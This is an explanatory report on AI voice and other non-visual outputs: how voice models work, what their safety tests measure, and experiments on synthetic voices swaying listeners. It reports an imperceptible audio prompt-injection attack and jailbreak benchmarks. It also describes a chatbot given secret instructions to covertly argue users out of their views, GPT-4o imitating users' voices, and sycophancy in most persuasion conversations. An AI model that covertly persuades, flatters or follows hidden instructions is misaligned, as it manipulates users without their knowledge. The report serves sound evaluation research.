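# Sound, touch and other non-visual AI outputs: influence on people, hidden signals and how to test for them

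## Sound, touch and other outputs beyond text and images

A non-visual output is anything an AI system produces that a person does not see: speech, other sound, vibration, force, heat or smell. It reaches a person or another machine through a physical route called an output channel, such as a loudspeaker or a vibration motor. Safety researchers still test AI systems mainly on text and images, and they often judge a system that talks by a transcript of its words.

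More people encounter speech than any other non-visual AI output. More than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, according to *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), OpenAI's launch announcement for a new voice model. The figure includes dictation, in which a person speaks and gets text back.

### How a spoken request becomes a spoken answer

A cascaded system responds to speech with a chain of separate programs. A speech recogniser turns the recording into text. A language model, the kind of text-predicting program behind chatbots, writes a reply. A speech synthesiser turns the reply into sound, working out the pitch and pace mostly from the text. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way. OpenAI now describes that version's responses as "slow and stilted" and says that information could get lost between the models.

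A cascade mainly loses prosody, which is the pitch, loudness, pace and rhythm of speech. Prosody is one source of paralinguistic cues, the things in a voice that carry meaning beyond the words, such as emotion, age or sarcasm. *TASTE2* (2026) points out that only text passes from one part of a cascade to the next, so the user's emotion and speaking rate cannot influence the language model. For example, the model receives the same text whether the user says "I'm fine" cheerfully or in a trembling voice.

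The survey *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the cascade's written stages make errors easier to locate. The language model writes the reply as text, and the synthesiser adds only the delivery. The delivery of the same text can still vary, because some synthesisers also take the earlier conversation into account.

A native audio model takes in and produces sound directly. Software first extracts acoustic features from a recording. Some models then match those features to entries in a learned codebook, producing a sequence of audio tokens that the model can process much like pieces of written words. Others keep the features as continuous numbers and convert them into the same internal format as text. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* that tokens are tidier but lose some of the fine acoustic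 detail that continuous features keep.

A native audio model that speaks typically predicts audio tokens one after another, often with text tokens alongside or in between, and a decoder turns the audio tokens into a sound wave. Moshi, a speech model that Xu and colleagues describe, runs one stream of audio tokens for the user, another for itself, and an internal stream of text. Its theoretical delay is about 160 milliseconds. The text stream gives an outsider a partial view of what the model is doing.

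Written text specifies words and their order but very little about how they sound, so thousands of different recordings can share the same transcript. A native audio model generates one of those recordings token by token, and how it sounds can depend on anything in the conversation so far, including the user's tone. The tokens also represent more than speech, so the model can produce laughter, long pauses or music if its training audio contained them.

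OpenAI's earlier native model, Advanced Voice, did so by accident. The June 2025 entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announces subtler intonation and better expression of empathy and sarcasm. It also lists known faults, including unexpected changes in tone and pitch, and rare unintended sounds resembling advertisements, gibberish or background music. A transcript of the words would leave out the music, which no one had scripted.

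A speech model can take in tone without using it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) examined two speech models and found that both retained acoustic information but left it largely unused. Erasing the text-related information inside the models reduced their performance to near zero. Erasing the acoustic information lowered the performance of one of them, Ultravox, by 15.7% on a task with synthetic speech and only 3.1% on one with natural speech. These results concern how models understand speech and don't show how much a model's own voice can vary.

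### GPT-Live

OpenAI released GPT-Live on July 8, 2026. It is a native audio model, meaning that one model handles both incoming and outgoing sound (OpenAI, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). It is also full-duplex, so it can listen and speak at the same time. Advanced Voice had to wait for the user to stop speaking, and a brief pause or background noise could make it respond too early. GPT-Live chooses many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. It can say "mhmm" while the user is still talking.

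GPT-Live passes web searches and harder reasoning to a text model (GPT-5.5 at launch) and speaks the result when it arrives. Some of what a user hears therefore starts as text.

Full-duplex and native audio are separate properties. Advanced Voice was native but took turns. *DuplexCascade* (2026) describes a cascaded system that listens and speaks at once by cutting the conversation into very short chunks.

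GPT-Live-1 became the default voice model for paying users, and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini became the default for free users, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which also reports the company's safety tests. OpenAI replaced both with version 1.1 models in October. OpenAI says nearly everyone who uses voice in ChatGPT is now on GPT-Live, McNeal reported in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month* (2026). It plans to retire the older Standard and Advanced voices on December 11, 2026, but will keep Advanced for live video and screen sharing until GPT-Live can handle them.

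Users can ask GPT-Live to change its tone or pace during a conversation. Developers who build products on the model can set its tone, pace and style in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. The reviews company Yelp, for example, uses GPT-Live to answer calls about reservations and food orders. Callers hear the resulting voice but don't see the instructions behind it.

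A full-duplex conversation does not divide neatly into turns, so OpenAI has to reconstruct the written record. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, Uberti and Malkani (2026) describe how a server uses partial transcripts and timing to infer who is speaking and build a queue of messages. The text, timing and speaker of the newest message can all change until one speaker has held the floor for long enough. A short "mm hmm" from the assistant may not get its own message. The chat window and parts of OpenAI's analytics and safety infrastructure use these messages.

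OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* says that voice transcripts "are not verbatim records". Timing can also change on the way to the listener. According to Uberti and Malkani, if data arrives late, the streaming software stretches the audio slightly to cover the gap and then speeds it up to catch up. OpenAI stores audio clips from GPT-Live conversations for 30 days, so it can check more than the text. An evaluator would need a recording from the user's end to know exactly what the user heard.

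### Touch, heat and smell

Haptic output is output that people feel through the skin or muscles, such as a phone's vibration. Some game controllers and surgical robots also push back against the user's hand. An AI system can control such a device by sending it a command that specifies, for example, a strength and a duration. A log of that command records these values but not how the output felt to a particular person.

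Thermal output warms or cools the skin. Devices often use a small thermoelectric plate, which moves heat from one face to the other when current flows through it. Skin adapts to steady warmth, and people notice a fast temperature change more easily than a slow one of the same size.

Smell devices release scent into the air from cartridges or heated liquids. The scent reaches everyone nearby and lingers after the device switches off, so it is hard to aim or stop.

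### What people can hear

A young person with healthy hearing can hear tones from about 20 hertz (vibrations per second) to about 20,000 hertz. The upper limit falls with age, and many middle-aged adults hear little above 15,000. Engineers call sound below the human range infrasound and sound above it ultrasound. Hearing is most sensitive between roughly 2,000 and 5,000 hertz, and a tone near either end of the human range has to be much louder to be heard. Many ordinary loudspeakers and microphones work at frequencies that older adults cannot hear, so a recording can contain a tone that nobody in the room noticed.

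Loud sounds also hide quieter ones, an effect called masking. Someone who can just hear a cat scratching at 10 decibels in a quiet house might need 26 decibels to hear it over a vacuum cleaner. The amount of masking is the difference between the two thresholds:

26 − 10 = 16 decibels

The decibel scale is logarithmic, so the scratching now needs about 40 times as much power to be heard (10^1.6 ≈ 40). Another listener might need 30 decibels in the same room. Masking is strongest when the two sounds are close in frequency. A loud sound can also hide a quiet one that comes up to about 100 milliseconds after it or about 20 milliseconds before it. The MP3 format saves space by using less precision for the parts of a recording that masking would keep listeners from hearing.

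Masking happens in the ear and the brain. A microphone picks up both sounds added together, and software can sometimes recover the quieter one. Whether a sound is inaudible therefore depends on the listener, the room and the other sounds playing.

### Three gaps

Transcripts, human attention and human hearing miss different things. The table gives an everyday example of each gap and what a tester would need to find it.

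| Gap | Everyday example | What a tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| What people perceive but a transcript omits | A voice assistant speaks the words "great idea" in a sarcastic tone, and the transcript reads as praise | The sound itself, and someone or something that can judge it |
| What affects people without their noticing | A person talks with a slow speaker and slows down too, without meaning to | A measurement of what people do, compared with people who heard something else |
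| What machines detect but people do not | Software finds a watermark in a voice clip that sounds ordinary to a listener | A detector suited to the signal |

A watermark is a hidden mark that lets someone check later where a recording came from. Supported GPT-Live audio has carried one since July 31, 2026, and OpenAI offers a public tool that detects it.

Saying that a sound influences people without their noticing can mean two things, which need different evidence. People may hear a warm voice clearly but not realise that its warmth is swaying them. Or the sound may be subliminal, meaning too faint, brief or indistinct to perceive consciously, in which case an effect is much harder to establish. A machine's ability to detect a sound is not evidence of either kind of influence. For example, a detector can read the watermark in a GPT-Live clip, but nothing suggests that the watermark changes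 the listener's mind.

### People and machines, inputs and outputs

Influence on a person is a change in what the person believes, feels or does, so researchers need human participants and a comparison group to measure it. They can test a signal to a machine without participants by counting how often a receiver decodes it correctly.

The source of the signal also matters. In an input attack, an outsider plants something in the audio that the system takes in. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the tested models acted on instructions hidden in third-party audio as if the user had given them. An output risk lies in the sounds the AI system itself makes. It can come from training, as with the stray music in Advanced Voice, or from an operator who writes a pressuring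 tone into the system prompt.

Researchers have studied inputs far more than outputs. Aloufi and colleagues compare eight earlier evaluations of audio models, all of which study how a model responds to audio it is fed. Such experiments can show that a machine will act on a signal that people miss, but they are not evidence that any deployed AI system sends such signals.

The two problems overlap when one device's microphone picks up sound from another device's loudspeaker, because the sound is then an output of one system and an input to the other. A voice on television can activate a smart speaker in the same room. Researchers have also built commands that a voice system carries out but people nearby do not hear. A device can also respond to its own sound. Xu and colleagues cite work on false interruptions, in which a system's microphone picks up residual sound from its own playback and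 the system treats it as the user interrupting.

Voice systems also have to work out whether speech is meant for them. OpenAI warns that GPT-Live may respond when people are talking to one another, and that background speech or other sounds can trigger it even after a user has asked it to wait. If a customer's voice assistant phoned a restaurant that uses GPT-Live to answer calls, the two AI systems would exchange sound directly, and the people responsible for them might see only the transcripts.

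The harm a stray sound can do depends on what the receiving system is allowed to do without asking the user. Since September 2026, GPT-Live has been able to use plugins, which connect it to a user's other apps. On the web and on phones, actions that need the user's approval bring up an on-screen prompt, and ChatGPT does not accept spoken approval. A voice from a nearby loudspeaker might request such an action but could not approve it.

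## What safety tests of voice models measure today

Developers test voice models for safety before release, and researchers have built public benchmarks. Most of these tests measure whether a model gives a harmful answer to a harmful spoken request, and testers usually judge this from the words of the reply. A few tests examine how the reply sounds, mainly to check that the model is using an approved voice.

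Much of the evidence comes from system cards (Google calls them model cards), in which developers describe how they tested a model and what they found. Companies also run tests they never publish, so they may have tested for something a card doesn't mention.

### GPT-4o in 2024

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) covers the native audio model that ran the first version of Advanced Voice. Between March and June 2024, more than 100 outside testers red teamed the model, meaning they tried to make it misbehave. Together they spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. Ten tested the earliest version in single exchanges, and in the last phase 65 held real-time conversations through the iPhone app. The testers' fields included steganography, which is hiding a message inside something that looks innocent, but the risks OpenAI later listed do not include hidden messages.

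To reuse its many written safety tests on GPT-4o, OpenAI turned the prompts into speech with its synthesiser, Voice Engine, fed the recordings to the model and scored the replies. It scored only the words of a reply, except where the sound needed direct evaluation, as with voice cloning.

GPT-4o avoided unsafe content 95% of the time in the text version of these tests and 93% of the time in the audio version. It avoided needless refusals 81% of the time in text and 82% in audio. OpenAI concluded that its text-based safety training carried over to speech. To score the audio version, it transcribed each spoken reply and ran the transcript through its standard text classifier. A transcript shows whether the model refused but omits its tone of voice, so a refusal in a mocking voice would have scored the same as a polite one.

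The main exception to word-based scoring was checking whose voice the model used. In rare cases during OpenAI's testing, GPT-4o unintentionally imitated the user's voice. To prevent this, OpenAI trained the model to use a few preset voices created with actors. It also built a classifier that checks the audio as the model speaks and blocks the output if the voice does not match the chosen preset.

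In English, the classifier had a recall of 1.0, meaning it caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's test set. The set included other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and recordings of people. Precision was 0.96, so about 4 in every 100 alarms were false. In other languages precision was 0.95, and OpenAI acknowledged that the system was cutting off more of those conversations than necessary.

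The classifier checks who seems to be speaking. An approved voice can still whisper, plead or sound sarcastic, and the card has no comparable figures for how it speaks.

OpenAI described the limits of its own method. Transcripts don't capture background noises, sound effects or unexpected voices in the generated audio. Synthetic prompts may not reflect the intonation, background noise and overlapping talk of real use. OpenAI had anecdotal evidence that poor recordings, noise, echoes and interruptions sometimes made the model less safe.

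OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech because such content "may be more evocative or harmful" when heard than when read. But its safeguard, a text classifier, checked only a transcript of the user's request. It could block a request for erotic speech but could not detect a reply that was erotic only in its delivery.

Most of the other audio results concern how GPT-4o responds to the user's voice. OpenAI tested the model with its system voices and with 27 English voice samples of speakers from many countries. Accuracy was slightly but not significantly lower with the more varied voices, and safety behaviour did not differ overall. With further training, the model correctly refused to identify a speaker by voice 98% of the time, up from 83%. It responded appropriately to 84% of questions about a speaker's personal traits, such as intelligence or accent, up from 60%.

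### GPT-Live in 2026

For GPT-Live, OpenAI built two new sets of tests around the ways people use voice. The first set starts from recordings of conversations that users had agreed to share. OpenAI removed personal information, transcribed the audio, generated a response from the new model and evaluated that response for safety. It chose cases that Advanced Voice had not handled well, so the scores do not measure how often GPT-Live gives unsafe responses in ordinary use.

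GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 on emotional reliance (users depending emotionally on the model), down from 0.88 for Advanced Voice. The smaller GPT-Live-1 mini scored 0.95 on sexual content, down from 0.97 for its predecessor. Higher scores are better, but neither drop was statistically significant. On the other tests in this set, the new models generally did as well as the old ones or better.

The emotional reliance score rates how the model responds to a recorded prompt. It cannot show whether people grow more attached to GPT-Live than to Advanced Voice, or whether the voice affects their attachment. OpenAI would have to study users over time to find out.

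For the second set, OpenAI wrote prompts based on its safety policies, including rare and borderline cases, and converted them into speech. GPT-Live did at least as well as Advanced Voice in every category. OpenAI cautions that strong results on these prompts may not carry over to real conversations, where context is often ambiguous and some users keep trying to steer the model towards unsafe replies.

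The real recordings improve on the 2024 method, which used synthetic speech for its prompts. But OpenAI does not say whether its graders worked from the sound of GPT-Live's replies or from their words.

Red-teamers from inside and outside the company also tested GPT-Live with its system-level safeguards switched off. They began before the model had any safety training and completed two more rounds as OpenAI improved it. Their categories were:

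- child-coded voice
- impersonation
- speaker identification
- identification of sensitive traits
- self-harm
- emotional reliance
- scams and manipulation
- changes to the audio itself, which OpenAI calls audio-specific perturbations

Several of these categories depend on sound. For example, a tester has to hear a reply to know whether it impersonates someone. OpenAI found that the model followed the company's policies on voice cloning and impersonation by default, and the company concentrated on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm instead. OpenAI reports that later rounds confirmed the fixes were robust, but it gives no success rates or number of testers.

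OpenAI also monitors both sides of live conversations. Its system can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources as text or end the call.

The GPT-Live card contains no persuasion experiment, and the closest test it includes is red-teaming on scams and manipulation. In 2024, persuasion was one of four categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its scheme for tracking severe risks, and the company measured how GPT-4o's voice changed listeners' opinions. For GPT-Live, OpenAI considered the categories of biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

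### Google's audio models

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), the card for a model that holds spoken conversations, reports figures for capability but none for safety. The model scored 95.9% on Big Bench Audio, a test of reasoning about recordings, and 36.1% on Audio MultiChallenge, which tests long spoken conversations. Two outside firms, Artificial Analysis and Scale AI, ran those tests. The model scored 90.8% on a third test, of travel-booking tasks, which Google ran itself. Google converted the written prompts for that test into speech, as OpenAI had done for GPT-4o.

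On safety, Google DeepMind describes automated tests, evaluations by specialist teams and a review before release. Its policies prohibit six kinds of content:

- child sexual abuse material
- hate speech
- dangerous content
- harassment
- sexually explicit content
- medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus

A reader could usually recognise any of these from a transcript, although the way a mild sentence is spoken can turn it into harassment. For risks and mitigations, Google points to the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, the general-purpose model it built Flash Live on.

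Google publishes some safety figures for its general-purpose models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* compares the model with its predecessor on text safety, safety across languages, responses to images, unjustified refusals and "tone", an automated check on whether the model refuses in an objective tone. Gemini 3 Flash replies in text, so the tone check concerns wording.

In its August 2026 model card, *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)*, Google DeepMind lists as a known limitation that the translation model's voices can be inconsistent. A voice may shift after a long pause, or the model may stay on one voice while several people speak in quick succession. A listener could then attribute a correctly translated sentence to the wrong person. The card does not give a rate for this problem.

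Google has since released newer voice models. Gemini 3.8 Live came out on September 15, 2026 (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking*). Two speech synthesisers followed on September 23, and *Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello* (Rechis and Cowen, 2026) called them "our most expressive audio models yet". Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, lists a joint card for all four models, last updated on September 24.

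### A survey of 38 speech models

The cards of two companies may not be typical. *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the published documentation of 38 models that accept speech and follow instructions. Only 11 had a documented safety evaluation that specified the test languages. Three of the 38 (8%) had one in any language besides English. The broadest evaluation was of Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, which its developers tested in eight languages using unreleased data.

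Three more models, including Amazon's voice model Nova 2.0 Sonic, had some safety testing, but their developers did not specify the languages. Savoldi and colleagues recorded safety training and both automated and manual tests for Nova 2.0 Sonic, but found no details of the inputs or outputs that Amazon tested. They recorded neither safety training nor safety tests for xAI's Grok Voice Agent.

To build the list, Savoldi and colleagues looked for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They added four proprietary models and kept only the latest version in each family. They left out single-purpose systems such as speech recognisers. They then searched each model's card and technical report for eight terms:

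- red teaming
- toxicity
- safety
- jailbreak
- responsible
- security
- fairness
- attack

This method measures what developers have written down, so it would miss unpublished tests. It could also miss published tests that developers described in other terms, such as "impersonation" or "emotional reliance". It gives a little-used research model the same weight as one with millions of users. The list includes OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, a voice model for developers, but not GPT-Live.

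Documentation is also a poor guide to how safely a model behaves. In tests by Savoldi and colleagues, gpt-realtime-2 gave the fewest unsafe replies of eight models, although their survey lists no safety evaluation for it. Phi-4-Multimodal, one of the best-documented models, gave harmful or borderline replies in up to 44% of cases.

### Public benchmarks

Those results come from RedVox, a benchmark that Savoldi and colleagues built from human voices. Fifty-two researchers at seven institutions adapted written test prompts in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Some prompts concern crime, weapons or self-harm, and others contain stereotypes about social groups.

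In a speech request, the participant reads the harmful part aloud and adds a short written question. In an audio request, the whole request is written, and the model also receives six seconds of silence, background noise or babble. The harmful content is equivalent in both cases, so the comparison shows whether the model's response changes when that content is spoken.

A language model, GPT-5.5, sorted each reply into one of four classes. Safe replies recognise the problem and discourage it, unsafe replies go along with the request, and controversial replies fall between the two. The fourth class, safe by accident, covers replies that are harmless only because the tested model misunderstood the request.

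The unsafe rate ranged from 1.1% for gpt-realtime-2 to 21.9% for Voxtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Another 9.9% of gpt-realtime-2's replies were safe only because the model misunderstood the request. Across all eight models, 5.1% of replies to English requests were unsafe, compared with 10.0% in the other languages.

Speech made problematic replies more likely. After accounting for differences between models, languages and topics, Savoldi and colleagues found that the odds of a controversial or unsafe reply to a purely written request were 0.38 times the odds for a speech request. Put the other way round, speech raised the odds by a factor of about 2.6:

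1 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 2.6

Voxtral gave more harmful replies to a written request when it came with a silent recording than when it came alone. Savoldi and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of audio makes open-weight models less safe. The proprietary models showed no such consistent pattern, which fits OpenAI's finding that GPT-4o was almost as safe in speech as in text.

RedVox covers only five European languages, all of which current models handle well, and each test is a single exchange. No request is entirely spoken. None uses a jailbreak, a prompt crafted to get around a model's safety training, so deliberate attacks might produce worse results.

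Only half of the participants agreed to have their voice recordings released publicly, which left 26 voices and 3,414 test items. In a questionnaire afterwards, 61.5% said they were uncomfortable releasing recordings of themselves speaking harmful content. More than half felt more personally responsible for a harmful prompt when they spoke it than when they wrote it. Synthetic voices avoid these problems, and most earlier benchmarks use them.

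The table compares RedVox with four other public benchmarks. JALMBench and AJailBench test resistance to jailbreaks. AudioTrust covers a wider range of concerns, including fairness and privacy. AHELM is a general evaluation of audio models, and one part of it, PARADE, tests whether a model's answers change with the speaker's apparent age or gender.

| Benchmark | Input tested | Output scored | Judge |
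|---|---|---|---|
| JALMBench | Jailbreaks in text and synthetic English speech | Words of the reply | Language model |
| AJailBench | Jailbreaks in synthetic English speech, including altered recordings | Words of the reply | Language model |
| AudioTrust | Mainly synthetic speech, on safety, fairness and privacy among other topics | Words of the reply | Language model |
| AHELM | Audio with text, on a broad range of skills and risks | Written answer (multiple choice in PARADE) | Answer matching or a language model |
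| RedVox | Human speech in five languages, or text with background audio | Written reply | GPT-5.5, working from text |

Safety tests of voice models differ much more in their inputs than in how they score outputs. Researchers have varied the speaker, language, background noise and form of attack, then scored the reply as they would a chatbot's. This is reasonable for testing whether a model will give instructions for a crime, because the instructions are equally dangerous in any tone of voice. Text judges are also more reliable at present. Savoldi and colleagues used one partly because audio judges, which score the audio directly, still perform poorly.

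GPT-5.5, acting as the judge, disagreed with the human labels on 51 of 250 replies. Of these errors, 47 involved the "controversial" class and 4 confused a safe reply with an unsafe one. The judge was good at telling safe replies from unsafe ones in clear cases, at least when the harm was in the words.

### The sound of the reply

In a survey of 38 models, Savoldi and colleagues recorded the inputs and outputs covered by each of the 11 documented safety evaluations. All 11 used speech as an input, but 10 covered only text outputs, even for some models that can also produce speech, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni. The other evaluation, of the Korean and English model Raon Speech, covered both text and speech outputs.

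Tests of how a reply sounds mostly look for obvious faults, such as the wrong voice. OpenAI also built filters to block music in GPT-4o's output, but gave no accuracy figures for them, and it instructed an early version of Advanced Voice not to sing. Its red-teamers noticed that the model sometimes spoke a foreign language with a non-native accent. OpenAI recorded this as a limitation but did not measure how often it happened.

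Voice matching is easier to test than tone because a preset voice provides a fixed standard. OpenAI could collect recordings that matched the preset and recordings that did not, then count the classifier's mistakes. A pressuring or seductive tone has no such standard, because listeners may disagree about it and a tone that suits a bedtime story may be wrong for a call about a debt. A tester would need ratings from several people before counting a tone classifier's mistakes.

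These tests do not cover touch. The voice models that OpenAI and Google describe in their cards produce no vibration, force or heat, and none of the five benchmarks in the table tests for such outputs. Google DeepMind lists five robotics cards under a separate heading from the cards for its audio models.

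## How a synthetic voice influences what people believe, choose and feel

A voice assistant that recommends a hotel can sway a customer through its words, meaning the reasons it gives and the facts it leaves out. Its delivery can also sway them, including its prosody and how old, friendly or expert it sounds. The spoken medium may matter too. People usually read faster than they listen, for example, and a listener cannot glance back at an earlier sentence.

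To isolate one of these influences, an experiment has to hold the other two constant, which is hard with a chatbot. If a developer instructs a model to sound more engaging, it may both speak more warmly and choose different words, and either change could affect the user.

### Five voice styles in Mandarin

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, varied the delivery of synthetic speech and changed its words only slightly. They used female voices because many commercial assistants have them, and Mandarin because it uses pitch to tell words apart. All the recordings came from a commercial speech engine by the Chinese company Xunfei.

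The voices had five styles: authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent and uncertain. Each style had a normal and an exaggerated version, and a neutral voice resembling an ordinary assistant served as the baseline. In a preliminary test, 24 listeners identified the style correctly 72.2% of the time. They could barely tell the two intensities apart, with 55.7% accuracy compared with about 50% for guessing.

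In the main study, 36 people with an average age of 22.6 heard neutral, normal and exaggerated voices on a website that imitated voice shopping and voice question-answering. The product information was genuine, but the answers to the questions were false, so participants who trusted the answers more were trusting misinformation.

Each setting had three tasks. First, the voice promoted one of several options and the participant chose among them. Then it urged the participant to buy a product or believe a claim. Finally, it tried to play something down, such as a shopper's wish to return a product.

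The first task produced the largest changes. Participants chose the promoted answer to a question 27.2% of the time with a neutral voice and 81.8% with an emotional one. An authoritative voice raised the rate from 22.7% to 77.3%, and a friendly voice raised it from 34.8% to 55.9%. The three starting rates all come from neutral speech, so the 12-point spread between them must be due to the material or chance. The emotional and authoritative voices each raised the rate by 54.6 percentage points, far more than that spread.

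The paper's abstract highlights an increase of 2,027.6%. It comes from the shopping setting, where an exaggerated authoritative voice raised the selection rate from 2.9% to 61.7%:

(61.7 − 2.9) ÷ 2.9 ≈ 20.28

The rise of 58.8 percentage points is large, but the relative increase is so high mainly because only about one of the 36 people (2.9%) chose the product at first.

The emotional voice had mixed effects on trust. When it was used to encourage belief in a claim, participants' trust rose slightly, from 4.97 to 5.20 on a seven-point scale. In the question-answering task where it was used to play information down, trust fell from 4.41 to 3.47. That fall fits the task's purpose, but one participant instead explained it by saying that the emotion made the information "seem less objective". Friendly and urgent voices reduced trust even when they were used to encourage belief, with a drop from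 4.78 to 3.85 for the urgent voice.

Exaggeration often weakened or reversed an effect, although the authoritative voice's effect kept growing in the shopping task. The table gives some of the results at all three levels, with ratings on seven-point scales.

| Task | Voice | Neutral | Normal | Exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a product | Authoritative | 2.9% | 35.3% | 61.7% |
| Choosing an answer | Authoritative | 22.7% | 77.3% | 76.4% |
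| Intention to buy | Urgent | 3.50 | 3.74 | 3.24 |
| Trust when the voice discouraged returns and bad reviews | Emotional | 3.06 | 3.67 | 3.47 |

When participants chose a product, the emotional and friendly voices also helped at normal intensity but became less effective when exaggerated. One participant said that urgency motivated them at first but then made them resist. Twenty of the 36 participants strongly disliked voices that conveyed false urgency.

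Participants could clearly hear these voices, unlike the messages in research on subliminal perception. In a debriefing, they identified the styles with 76.1% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues saw no sign of suspicion during the tasks, and the few people who noticed a change of voice took it for a normal feature of shopping or news. In later interviews that used recordings of their sessions, many said the voice had mattered to them, and six said it often outweighed the content.

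The study does not fully isolate the effect of delivery, because Zhang and colleagues adjusted some of the texts to suit the voices. All participants also did the three tasks in the same order. The study used 36 young Chinese adults and a mock shop, so the direction of the biggest effects is more believable than their exact size. Listeners who speak another language might respond differently to the same styles.

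### The same instructions in a male or female voice

*The Sound of Persuasion* describes a much larger experiment, in which 4,300 people spoke by phone with AI agents. Each agent tried to change the person's view on a political topic. All the agents used the same prompt, and the researchers randomly gave each one a male-sounding or a female-sounding voice.

The female- and male-sounding voices were equally persuasive overall. But taking positions that clashed with gender stereotypes made the female-sounding voices, and not the male-sounding ones, less persuasive, a difference that the overall average doesn't show.

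This design comes closer than the Mandarin study to isolating the effect of delivery, but it can't guarantee identical words because the agents composed their replies during the call. A caller who speaks differently to a woman's voice will get different replies. The experiment also varied only one aspect of delivery, so it does not show whether an anxious or flattering tone would have changed anyone's mind.

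*Voice Persuades* (2019) reports four experiments on whether human speakers can gain influence by adjusting how they talk. It starts from the premise that attempts to persuade through wording often fail, which may leave room for delivery to help. People trying to persuade adjust pitch, pace and loudness together, so results from human speakers don't show which single change in a synthetic voice would have the same effect.

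### Changing opinions in conversation

In 2024 OpenAI measured whether GPT-4o's voice could change political opinions. More than 3,800 people either listened to an audio clip or had a conversation, and the speaker was either GPT-4o or a human. The AI clips shifted opinions 78% as much as the human clips did, and the AI conversations shifted them 65% as much as the human conversations. A week later the effect had almost disappeared.

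That experiment compared an AI speaker with a human one, so both the words and the delivery differed. GPT-4o might have had weaker arguments, a less convincing voice or both. OpenAI has since retired the model, and the result is now mainly of historical interest.

Persuasion does not always fade within a week. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) includes an experiment on attitudes to immigration with 5,198 participants. Some watched a video of a human advocate, which moved attitudes by 0.349 scale points at first and by 0.196 five weeks later. More than half of the effect had lasted:

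0.196 ÷ 0.349 ≈ 0.56

A text chatbot did about as well as the video both times. The topics and measures differed from OpenAI's, so the contrast is not evidence that the effects of speech fade faster than those of text.

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, October 2026) tested spoken conversation in more detail. The researchers randomly assigned 616 people in the UK to four groups. Three groups talked to GPT-4o about feminism for up to 12 minutes and could interrupt it. For one group, the researchers told the model to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, and for another, that it had gone too far. For the third, they gave it no position. They did not instruct the model to persuade anyone.

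The control group recorded a short statement of their own views without talking to an AI. The comparison helps separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of thinking aloud about the subject.

Participants rated their opinion before and afterwards on an 11-point scale from 0 (feminism has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). Compared with the control group, and after adjustment for people's starting opinions, the conversations had these effects:

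- assigned "not far enough": −0.96
- assigned "too far": +0.38
- no assigned position: −0.37

All three effects were statistically significant. In the third, GPT-4o moved people towards "not far enough" even without instructions to take a side. In that group and the "not far enough" group, the effect was stronger among people who had disagreed with the model at the start.

Frantzi and colleagues varied the model's stance, not its tone, using a cascade system built around GPT-4o. The experiment shows that different arguments can move people in opposite directions when a synthetic voice delivers them. It cannot show whether the voice helped, because no group had the same conversation in writing.

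Differences in how GPT-4o argued the two stances may help explain why one worked better. It gave new facts or examples in 98% of the "not far enough" conversations and 88% of the "too far" ones. When arguing "too far", it hedged more and changed the subject more often. It engaged with the stated reasons of 24.5% of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 82.7% in the other assigned group. Frantzi and colleagues suspect that the model's training left it better able to argue "not far enough", and add that good arguments for "too far" may be scarcer.

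They also looked for sycophancy, which they define as protecting the user's opinion from real challenge, either by agreeing or by softening every disagreement. It appeared in 98.2% of conversations with no assigned stance and in about 87% of the others, but it was not associated with opinion change. The estimated difference was −0.05 points, with an uncertainty (standard error) of 0.25.

That null result is weaker than it looks. An approximate 95% interval runs from −0.54 to +0.44:

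−0.05 ± 1.96 × 0.25

So a link as large as the whole effect of the "too far" stance is still possible. Nearly all the conversations were sycophantic, so there were few others to compare them with. Frantzi and colleagues also did not assign sycophancy at random, and they treat the finding as descriptive.

The measure also excluded tone, because a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, coded the conversations from written transcripts. Its coding matched the human coding about 92% of the time.

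When the model was sycophantic, people felt more agreement with it, enjoyed the conversation more and rated the model as more persuasive. But the conversations they rated as more persuasive had not necessarily changed their minds more. Asking users whether a voice persuaded them is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their opinions before and after the conversation.

Frantzi and colleagues measured opinions only straight after the conversation. They suggest that small shifts could add up over daily use, but a field experiment published in November 2026 gives some reason to doubt this. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a chatbot platform with 3,160 recruited users. For eight weeks, some of them used a chatbot that followed secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone)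 whenever it could raise the topic without arousing suspicion.

Over the eight weeks, the chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely opinions vary). A single openly persuasive conversation in a survey shifted them by 0.36, roughly ten times as much. The experiment varied the chatbot's arguments but not its voice. Still, it suggests that a large effect in a short, focused conversation may shrink when people use AI for their own purposes and the subject comes up only occasionally.

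### Voice compared with text

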